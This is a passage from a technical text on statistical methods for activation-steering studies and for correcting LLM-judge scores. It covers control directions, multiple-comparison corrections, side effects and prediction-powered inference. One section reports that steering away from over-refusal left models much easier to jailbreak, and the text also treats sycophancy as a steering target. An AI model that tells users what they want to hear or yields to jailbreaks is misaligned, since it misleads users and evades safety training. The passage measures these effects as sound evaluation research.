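A change can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with an equivalence margin of ten points. Four models differed significantly between the two languages on McNemar's test, but no difference was larger than 4.8 points, so all were within the margin. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for most studies of agreement.

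A model can change even when its agreement with human judgements stays equivalent. With enough items, the masked shift above would pass an equivalence test on raw agreement. Someone who claims that an intervention had no side effects should also test the yes rate and the rates of both kinds of error for equivalence, and report how many answers changed compared with how many change in a rerun without the intervention.

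### Many layers and strengths

A steering study with 32 layers and five strengths has 160 settings to test. If none had any effect, about eight would still reach p < 0.05 on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/160, or about 0.0003. The drop from 75% to 70%, with a p-value of about 0.01, would no longer be significant. Holm's method protects equally well against even one false positive and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/160, the next with 0.05/159 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than either method, and also less strict than the related Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure used in the Alternative Annotator Test. It is better suited to mapping which layers seem to matter than to supporting a claim about one particular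 layer.

These corrections must cover every comparison researchers made, including those they don't report. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Mandujano Reyes found five significant differences among 15 pairs of models before correction and three afterwards.

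Bonferroni and Holm are somewhat too strict when tests share items, as tests of neighbouring layers do. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, six uncorrected comparisons among four equally good models gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, rather than the 26% expected from independent tests. A bootstrap can use this overlap by drawing the same items for every setting in each round and recording the largest chance deviation across settings. It then sets the threshold from these deviations.

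Testing several outcomes, such as agreement, yes rate, misses and false alarms, also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models accept false statements in a text, names one comparison for one model as its primary test and labels all the others exploratory. The primary test then needs no correction and keeps its full power, as long as the researchers choose it before they see the results.

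Correction does not fix the inflated estimate for the best of many settings, and the inflation can be large. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for the text part of a question in models that also read images, and used the result to adjust the models' answers. They measured accuracy on six visual tasks, not agreement with people, but the selection problem is the same. When they chose the best strength of the change for each task on the same items they used to measure the gain, accuracy rose by an average of 3.9 points across seven models. When they chose the strength on the other tasks, the average gain was 0.9 points. With one fixed strength for all tasks and models, it was about zero.

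The fixed strength helped one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Over 771 questions, it corrected 75 errors and made 50 correct answers wrong (p = 0.025). The p-value is weak evidence by itself, because the change was not significant on any single task after a Bonferroni correction, and this was one of seven models, three of which did worse with the same strength. It would be reasonable to try the method again on this model with new questions.

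Confirming the chosen setting on held-out items avoids this problem and may need fewer items than a correction does. With 14% discordant items, detecting a five-point change at the Bonferroni threshold for 160 settings takes about 1,100 items. A researcher with 880 could choose the setting on half of them and test it once on the other 440 at the ordinary 5% level, with 80% power if the chosen setting changes agreement by five points. But 440 items may be too few to pick a good setting out of 160. If the chosen setting fails the test, trying the second-best setting on the same held-out items brings back the selection problem.

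## Finding out whether the intended concept caused the change

A paired test can show that steering lowered agreement from 75% to 70%, but not why. Suppose a researcher added a direction for moral goodness to the model's activations. The model may now judge moral goodness differently. But a large enough change to its activations could also make it worse at every kind of question. Or, if the examples of moral goodness used to compute the direction all contained the word "yes", the model may say yes more often.

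An effect has high specificity if it comes from the intended concept and not from disturbing the model in general. (This differs from the specificity used to calculate balanced accuracy.) To test whether an effect is specific to the concept, researchers run other interventions that resemble the original in everything except the concept.

### Comparison directions

The simplest comparison is a random direction. The researcher draws one random number for each activation, scales the resulting vector and adds it at the same layer. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction, or 0.014 if d is 5,000. Adding a random direction therefore shows the effect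 of a change that is almost unrelated to the concept.

Random vectors are a weak test of whether the intended concept caused the change, as Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models ten worked examples of a task, scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and then tried to restore it by adding a vector built from correct prompts. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. On English-to-Spanish translation, Llama's vector had an effect of 0.82, and no comparison vector of the same length exceeded 0.09. On turning verbs into the past tense, Qwen's vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector, but the vector for a different task, at the same length, did at least as well as the intended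 one.

Random directions are an even weaker comparison for directional ablation, because removing one takes away, on average, only 1/d of whatever lies along the concept direction, where d is the number of dimensions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared removing the concept direction with removing a random one for 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66% on average. The median ratio of this reduction to the one from a random direction was over 2,500. The paper points out that the random result reflects the number of dimensions, not the concept. Removing another direction along which the activations vary just as much would be more informative.

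Scrambled labels give a closer comparison. If d₁ to dₙ are the differences in activations between the positive and negative members of n pairs of examples, the original direction is their average. The control flips a coin for each pair and swaps its labels if the coin lands tails:

v(scrambled) = (1/n) · Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

This keeps the texts, the layer and the method but breaks the link with the concept.

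The researcher can also reverse the direction by adding −v, which should move the model's ratings the opposite way if the concept is responsible. This test uses the ratings rather than agreement, because agreement can fall in both cases. If a model already rates sentences much as people do, steering it to be either harsher or more generous will reduce agreement. Reversal doesn't help to test ablation, because ablating v and −v gives the same result.

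In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that reversing the steering direction reduced sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) but not hallucination (making things up). He steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using settings chosen on multiple-choice questions, and had them write free answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with the reversed direction, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the original direction. The average hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Both directions most likely disturbed the models enough to make them invent more, although nobody checked these scores against human ratings.

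Testing the intervention at several strengths shows whether its effect grows steadily or appears only when the model starts to break down. A steady rise does not prove that the intended concept caused the change, because general damage also grows with strength. The comparison directions therefore need to be tested at several strengths too.

### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Researchers usually give comparison vectors the same length as the original. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the length as a fraction of the activations' typical length, because activations are longer in larger models. This makes doses easier to compare across models, but two vectors of equal length can still disturb the same model very differently.

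One can measure the disturbance directly on neutral prompts, which are ordinary texts unrelated to the concept. With p for the probability of each possible next token before the intervention and q for its probability afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

It is zero if the predictions stay the same. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector v,

KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

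where F is a matrix, the Fisher information, that describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, show how to get it by tracing the sensitivity of the final layer back through the layers in between.

Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another. At a strength of 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.08 for the first and 0.0008 for the second. The second vector would have to be ten times as long to produce the same divergence as the first. If it were used as the control at equal length, the first direction would seem special merely because its KL divergence was a hundred times larger.

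Matching the KL divergence at some value κ removes this problem. The effect on a behaviour score s is then approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The dose is the same for every direction, so differences in effect come from how well each one targets the behaviour for the amount of disturbance it causes. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts, however, and two directions that disturb encyclopedia articles equally may not disturb conversations equally.

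Raj used all of these comparisons at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Controls with matched length, scrambled labels or matched KL divergence each changed it by an average of between −0.011 and 0.014 in each model. Averaging can hide the effect of scrambled-label directions, because they are as likely to point away from the concept as towards it and their effects cancel. Raj also checked whether steering beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 comparison directions. In Llama 3.1, it did so in 91% of cases against random directions of equal length, but in only 53% against scrambled-label directions.

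### SteerCheck: 960 comparisons at a matched dose

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined a single steering direction much more closely and fixed most of the rules in advance. They built a direction against sycophancy from paired examples and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Over 128 test items, steering raised the average gap between the model's raw preferences for two possible answers by 4.23.

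They compared this with 960 other directions: 320 random, 320 random within the eight dimensions where the activations varied most, and 320 with scrambled labels. For each direction, they searched for the strength that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without using the behaviour score.

| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of effects | Larger effect than the original | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the original |
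|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Random within eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 |

The p-value for scrambled labels is (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.016. The other two are each 1/321 before Holm's correction for three comparisons. Luo and colleagues had set the limit at 0.01, so the direction failed the comparison with scrambled labels and passed the other two. With only 100 comparison directions of each kind, the smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 0.03, and no direction could have passed.

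Nearly all of the steering effect depended on the direction's sign. The original direction raised the score by 4.23, and the reversed one lowered it by 3.90. Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the observed effect. This average measures the score's tendency to rise whichever way one pushes, because a random direction is as likely to come up as its opposite, so effects that reverse with the direction cancel out. If this kind of general disturbance had caused a quarter of the steering effect, the original direction would have raised the score by about 2.2 points more than the reversed one lowered it, but the difference was only 0.33.

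Luo and colleagues also required steering to do better than the controls on the items where it worked worst. The seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items was −1.5, so steering clearly moved the score the wrong way on at least seven of them. The direction failed this requirement against all three kinds of control, and therefore failed the test overall. They caution that nobody knows how often a truly specific effect would pass this part of the test. In a separate experiment, a direction for continuing English text in French did pass the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

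### Why scrambled directions resemble the original

A quarter of the scrambled-label directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original direction. The four that had a larger effect than the original had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly the same direction.

This happens because the pairs differ in similar ways. Suppose 400 pairs each have a difference of length 1, made up of a part of length 0.6 shared by all pairs and a part of length 0.8 unique to that pair, at right angles to all the other parts. If the coin tosses leave 220 pairs as they were and swap 180, the shared parts mostly cancel, leaving 0.6 × 40/400 = 0.06 in the average. The unique parts point in 400 different directions and average to a length of 0.8/√400 = 0.04. The shared part is still larger, and the average has a cosine of about 0.83 with the original vector. Once the researcher scales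 it up to the required dose, it is nearly the original intervention again.

Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u) / (root mean square length of dᵢ)

where u is the original direction scaled to length 1. A was 0.61 for their direction, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 sets of activations from two related Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

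Despite the resemblance, the p-value is valid as long as the labels within each pair would be interchangeable if there were no effect. Cosines can neither prove nor disprove that assumption. The test measures how often random relabelling would do at least as well as the original labels if it made no difference which member of a pair had the positive label, so relabellings that happen to recover most of the original direction belong in the count.

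Scrambled-label directions still contain some of the concept, so an effect that does not clearly exceed theirs may still be specific to the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

The cosines also show that the effect depended little on getting the direction exactly right. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by cosine, those around 0.3 had 73% of the original's effect and those around 0.5 had 85%. This is one behaviour at one layer, and the groups mix different kinds of direction, but it is a good reason not to conclude from a large effect that one has found *the* direction for a concept.

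### Explanations that travel with the label

The scrambled-label test cannot separate the intended concept from a property that always accompanies it. In the examples used to build the anti-sycophancy direction, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Swapping a pair's labels swaps both properties at once, so the test cannot distinguish resistance to flattery from a tendency to begin with "No".

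Changing the answer format can show whether the intended concept caused the change. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of behaviour in social settings that people had labelled taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering shifted the models' preference towards the target by 4.63 on a log-probability scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Under the five other assignments, the shift was between 3.00 and 4.13 towards the old letter and between −0.97 and 2.18 towards the intended meaning.

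So the directions mostly promoted a letter. If C were the most common human label, such steering could raise agreement without changing the model's grasp of social norms. But steering followed the meaning more than the letter on a different dataset of social judgements, and it also did so for one of the four models in a fuller test with other symbols and row orders.

Luo and colleagues used mirrored prompts to test another rival explanation, that a direction against sycophancy makes a model contradict the user rather than stick to the facts. Most tests can't distinguish these effects because they include only users who are wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. If a user says that wood conducts electricity better than copper, a model that corrects facts and a model that opposes the user will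 both favour copper. If the user says that copper conducts better, the first model will still favour copper, but the second will move towards wood.

Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model by its preference between complete answers and by the probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations. For both models and both scoring methods, steering raised the score for the correct fact when the user was wrong. When the user was right, the score fell in three of the four cases by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the 0.10 they had allowed. This pattern is more consistent with steering the models to oppose the user than to correct factual errors.

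The exception was Qwen's preference between complete answers, which moved towards the correct fact with both kinds of user. But the share of correct answers to mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, so this shift did not produce more correct answers.

If every user in an agreement study's test set is mistaken, a model that has merely started contradicting users will match the human labels more often.

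### What three raters found

Scores for prepared answers may not predict what a model writes. Luo and colleagues therefore had three people rate 1,368 free responses: 768 from the unsteered, steered and reverse-steered models, and 600 from comparison directions. The raters agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.985 on every question where the answers varied enough to calculate it.

| | Change in correct-fact rate, user wrong (lower 99% bound) | Change in correct-fact rate, user right (lower 99% bound) | Result |
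|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points (−9.4) | 0.0 points (0.0) | Failed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points (+4.7) | +3.1 points (−6.3) | Passed |

To pass, a model had to improve with mistaken users and lose no more than 10 points with users who were right. DeepSeek's gain of 17.2 points is a net 11 facts out of 64, and Qwen's is a single fact. These results reverse those from the scores, where only Qwen had a case without signs of opposition. With so few facts, and nearly all responses cut off at 64 tokens, neither result shows how the models would behave in a real conversation. But a researcher with only the scores would have wrongly picked Qwen as the model that corrects people in its own words.

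Luo and colleagues had also planned to label a much larger set of responses with a machine judge, Gemma-3-27B. When they first compared it with the three raters, its F1 score averaged over the categories was 0.56, well below the 0.80 they required, and it was zero for one of the main categories. They kept its 246,528 labels but treated them as exploratory. The human ratings therefore support the claim that steering made DeepSeek more factual than before, but not the claim that it did so more than the comparison directions would have.

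### Tasks that should not change

An intervention should also be specific, leaving behaviour other than its target unchanged. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three levels of specificity. First, the intervention should preserve unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Second, it should preserve behaviour closely related to the target. Third, that related behaviour should survive changed conditions, including deliberate attacks.

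They applied this to models that refuse too much, for instance by declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Five steering methods all reduced such refusals. The steered models largely kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and they still mostly refused harmful requests. But they were much easier to trick with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Researchers who tested only the first two levels would have concluded that the steering was safe.

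For the 68 moral sentences, the unrelated task could be arithmetic and the related task rating the sentences' grammar. The test under changed conditions would use reworded sentences.

The control tasks should be different from the tasks used to choose the intervention's strength. Raj picked the strongest settings that, allowing for uncertainty, lowered scores by no more than three percentage points on each of three standard tests. He then tried them on 64 mathematics problems that he had not used in choosing the settings, and accuracy fell by an average of 10 points. Taken separately, only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop, as expected with so few problems. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes measuring language quality, general abilities and safety at every strength tried, which shows where the damage begins.

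### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering for one behaviour changes another. They tested 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, using analogies and refusing risky requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each behaviour, they built a direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept it only if it reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52, 52 and 47 directions. They found the widest range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent, chose five strengths within it and generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at every strength. A machine judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored each response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For every pair of steered and measured behaviours, they fitted a line through the scores for each prompt and tested whether the average slope differed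 from zero, with a false-discovery correction across all pairs.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. Over the full range of strengths, the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others.

Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That is reassuring, but the check covered just six cases with one random seed. The main results also show that directions for many other behaviours can move a given score, so beating a random direction is little evidence of which concept was responsible. Directions for other concepts are a more demanding control, as they were for Qwen in the experiment by Shih and colleagues.

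Much of this comes from one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Many directions make the model either more elaborate, with more examples, explanations and suggestions, or more terse. Someone who steers for helpfulness and finds that people like the answers better should therefore check whether steering for elaborate answers has the same effect. However, around half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when this pattern is removed.

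The side effects are often asymmetric. Among pairs of concepts where steering towards each one changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between the two directions can predict this asymmetry, because the similarity is the same whichever direction is used for steering. Cosines and their variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering sometimes changed refusal even when the steering direction had a low cosine with the refusal direction. Researchers therefore can't rule out side effects from the geometry and have to measure them.

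All of these figures are changes in a machine judge's scores. A second judge from another company ranked responses very similarly (a correlation of 0.93), but two language models can share a bias. The human check was limited, with only one researcher rating 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours, starting from drafts by a language model. The judge's scores reached the required correlation of 0.70 with these ratings on only four behaviours. Some of the side effects may therefore be errors in the judge's scoring, for example if it rates any longer answer as more expert. The finding that side effects are common seems more reliable than the exact percentage.

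### Which controls a claim needs

Gao et al. and Luo et al. both argue that the evidence should match the strength of the claim. Their advice and the results above suggest these requirements for steering.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The intervention changed agreement | A paired test on new items and reruns of the unaltered model |
| The direction mattered, not just the size of the push | Random directions and directions for other concepts at equal KL divergence, the reversed direction, and several doses |
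| The named concept caused the change | All of the above, plus scrambled labels with their cosines, reassigned answer options and mirrored items |
| The intervention changed nothing else of importance | Unrelated and related tasks, also under changed conditions, with equivalence margins fixed in advance |
| The model's own writing improved | Human ratings of new responses, or a machine judge that has passed a check against people |
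| The effect was not specific | Proof that the same test can detect a specific effect of that size |

Researchers easily overlook the last requirement. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions whose cosine with ∇s, the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest, was known. Directions with a cosine of 0.15, about the same as the real direction's, raised the score by 3.94 but did not reliably beat all three kinds of control. A real effect of that size could therefore fail the comparison too.

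Even a specific effect does not show that steering recreated a state the model normally uses. The Llama vector that Shih and colleagues found to be specific was 26 times as long as the typical difference in activations between a scrambled prompt and a correct one. When they shortened it to the length of that typical difference, its effect fell from 0.82 to 0.02.

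## Using a machine judge to measure the change

Researchers who steer a model's writing often use a machine judge to score responses from before and after the intervention. The change in the judge's average score equals the change in people's average score only if the judge's average error is the same in both conditions. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee this, because an agreement figure is an average over all the outputs in the validation set.

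### When the intervention changes the judge's errors

Steering often alters style as well as content. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered models towards explaining things by analogy. At twice the strength that worked best, the original steering vector made one model repeat the word "imagine" over and over. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a small model's answers about climate change towards values such as social justice. GPT-4o rated the unsteered answers 4.16 out of 5 for fluency on average, and the steered ones about 4.0. A judge that rewards the word "imagine", or marks down clumsy sentences when it should look only at content, would make different errors on steered and unsteered answers.

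*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) constructs such a case with synthetic data. A new system prompt makes an AI coach's feedback plainer and shorter, and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, so its average score hardly changes (−0.08 points), even though its scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human scores.

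A second example uses 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters gave the topics similar scores (p = 0.47). The average score from six machine judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, but on a five-point scale it was 0.15 points too high for one topic and 0.06 too low for another. These errors produced a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002) that the raters' scores don't support.

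In Arawjo's simulations, better agreement did not always make such false findings rarer. For ratings on a five-point scale, they were most common when quadratically weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives narrow confidence intervals, so even a small bias towards one condition reaches significance. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time. The exact rates depend on the biases built into the simulated judges.

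### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Suppose people would pass a share x of a model's outputs. As in the comparison of judges by balanced accuracy, a judge with sensitivity s and false positive rate f then reports a pass rate of y = s·x + f·(1 − x). Solving for x gives the first correction:

x = (y − f) / (s − f)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machine judges. Researchers estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs labelled by both people and the judge.

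One of their examples is a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, which overrates models whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates those above. If an intervention raised the true rate from 50% to 80%, the judge would report a rise from 60% to 78%, an 18-point gain instead of 30, even though its error rates hadn't changed. The formula recovers the true rates, since (0.60 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.50 and (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.80.

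The correction assumes that s and f are the same in the calibration set as in the outputs being measured. This holds if the judge's errors depend only on whether people would pass an output, and not on its length, style or source. With n judged outputs, and a calibration set in which people passed m₁ outputs and failed m₀, the variance is approximately

( y(1 − y)/n + x²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − x)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (s − f)²

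The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so the correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. The standard error is twice the square root of the numerator when J = 0.5, and ten times that square root when J = 0.1. The estimate can then be below 0% or above 100%.

Since s and f come from separate groups of outputs, the calibration set doesn't need the same mix of good and bad outputs as the full set. Lee and colleagues start with about ten human labels of each kind, then collect more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

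### Correcting with the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's error rates. It subtracts the average gap between the judge and people on the calibration set:

x = y − g, where g = mean of (judge's label − human label)

With labels of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the difference on a single output is 1, 0 or −1. Its square is 1 whenever the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the m calibration outputs, the differences therefore have a variance of d − g². Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

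y(1 − y)/n + (d − g²)/m

The first term comes from the judged outputs and the second from the calibration set. The method also works for graded scores if you replace these terms with the variance of the judge's scores and the variance of the differences.

The calibration set must be a random sample of the outputs being measured. If people label only the short answers, or the ones they find easy, g applies only to those answers. Labels from other outputs can give the wrong g even when the judge's error rates are constant, because g also depends on the true pass rate. For the judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, g is +10 points when the true pass rate is 50% and −2 points when it is 80%. Subtracting 10 points from the judge's score of 78% for a model whose true pass rate is 80% would give 68%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction with error rates because it stays unbiased when the mix of good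 and bad outputs differs between the calibration set and the outputs being measured.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the judge:

x = human pass rate in the calibration set + λ·(judge's pass rate on the judged outputs − judge's pass rate in the calibration set)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the basic method. Researchers choose λ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

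### A rise of eight points that shrinks to one

Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 70% before an intervention to 78% after it, with 2,000 judged outputs in each condition. People also label another 100 outputs from each condition. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the judge passes 70 of these from before the intervention and 78 from after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60 | 62 |
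| Judge passes, people fail | 10 | 16 |
| People pass, judge fails | 5 | 4 |
| Both fail | 25 | 18 |

The judge overstates the pass rate by 5 points before the intervention (10 − 5) and by 12 points after it (16 − 4). Correcting for this lowers the pass rate from 70% to 65% before the intervention and from 78% to 66% after it, so the rise shrinks from eight points to one.

The judge and people disagree on 15% of outputs before and 20% after. The two variances are

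before: 0.70 × 0.30/2,000 + (0.15 − 0.05²)/100 = 0.00158

after: 0.78 × 0.22/2,000 + (0.20 − 0.12²)/100 = 0.00194

If the two conditions are independent, the standard error of the change is √(0.00158 + 0.00194) = 0.059. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 1 point plus or minus 12, so these data are compatible with either a fall of ten points or a rise of twelve.

More than nine-tenths of this variance comes from the human labels. Having the judge score a million outputs instead of 2,000 would narrow the margin only from 11.6 to 11.3 points. Reaching 5 points would take about 720 human labels per condition. Labelling responses to the same prompts in both conditions can narrow the margin without extra labels. If the judge's errors on the two responses to a prompt correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to about 8.5 points.

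The other methods give the same one-point change here but different margins.

| Method | Estimated change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8 points | 2.7 |
| Human labels alone | 1 point | 13.2 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1 point | 18.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 point | 11.6 |
| PPI++ | 1 point | 10.6 |

The judge's own margin is by far the smallest, but it leaves out the judge's bias. The judge's 4,000 extra judgements narrow the margin only from 13.2 points to 10.6 at best.

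### Why each condition needs its own calibration set

Now suppose the researcher had put all 200 human labels into one calibration set. The judge agrees with people on 82.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.59, and overstates the pass rate by 8.5 points on average. Subtracting 8.5 points from both pass rates gives 61.5% and 69.5%. The change now appears to have been corrected, but it is still 8 points because subtracting the same amount from both rates doesn't alter their difference.

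Pooling distorts the correction with error rates more. The corrected change becomes the judge's change divided by J. The pooled sensitivity is 122/131 and the pooled specificity is 43/69, so J is 0.55 and the "corrected" change is 14.4 points, with an interval from about 9 to 20. Dividing by J enlarges the judge's extra leniency after the intervention along with the real change.

A researcher might first test whether the judge's gap differs between the conditions and pool the labels if it doesn't. In this example, the gap grows by 7 points with a standard error of 5.8, which is not significant (p = 0.23). But with 100 labels per condition, the test would easily miss a shift in the judge that accounts for nearly the whole result.

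Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same thing happening with real judges. The comparison is between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but the arithmetic is the same as for one model before and after an intervention. Judges read each model's reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct one. The benchmark's answer key took the place of human labels, so the true difference was known. These are the results for one judge, Mistral Large, in percentage points in favour of Gemma:

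| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates from Qwen's answers only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate calibration | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In both subjects, correcting with borrowed error rates gave a worse estimate than not correcting. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the corrected estimate placed the better model 33 points below the other. In mathematics, the values of J were closer (0.52 and 0.40) and the interval for their difference included zero, yet correcting with borrowed error rates still produced a significant difference between two equally good models.

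Fiedler derives the bias. If researchers use model B's error rates to correct model A's score, the error in A's estimated pass rate is

( x·(s_A − s_B) + (1 − x)·(f_A − f_B) ) / J_B

where x is A's true pass rate. A judge that becomes more lenient towards everything raises both s and f, so the two parts add up instead of cancelling. This is the pattern to fear if steering makes text sound more confident. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for the first model, and when it was 0.3 higher for the second, the correction with shared error rates had more bias than the judge's raw scores.

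### Choosing a correction

Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when each condition has its own calibration set. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even its basic form has a smaller variance than the correction with error rates, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, whose argument concerns calibration sets with a different mix of outputs, a problem researchers can avoid by labelling a random sample from each condition. The correction with error rates remains useful when researchers can't collect new human labels but have good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, which is hard to get for a new intervention.

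A PPI++ interval can still miss the true difference by chance. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the interval lies entirely above it. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so the most likely explanation is that the one-third of questions chosen for calibration happened to favour Gemma. The second judge gave a very similar result, but this is not independent evidence because it used the same calibration questions.

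When labels are very scarce, a method that accepts some bias may be more accurate on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and the judge's two error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the error rates could also vary with the judge's confidence. Accepting some bias may be worthwhile when scoring one model, but it is riskier in a before-and-after comparison, because the biases in the two conditions are of unknown size and may not cancel.

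### How many labels evalstats requires

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, includes prediction-powered versions of nine common significance tests. Some are paired tests, such as the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suit an intervention study. Arawjo checked the tests by simulating judges with various biases and amounts of noise in 2,046 situations with no real difference, 200 times for each test. The corrected tests kept false positives close to the intended 5%, while ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores often did not. On the student essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random selections of which essays had human labels, the difference between topics was significant 5% of the time with this test.

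The package does not give corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The minimum of 15 is a judgement, only loosely based on the simulations and on earlier evidence that prediction-powered inference is unreliable with very few labels. Meeting it does not ensure adequate precision. In the worked example, 15 labels per condition would give a margin of 29 points, and 30 would give 21.

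Whether the judge is worth using depends on ρ, its correlation with the human labels. PPI++ makes m labels out of a total of N judged outputs worth about

m / (1 − ρ²·(1 − m/N))

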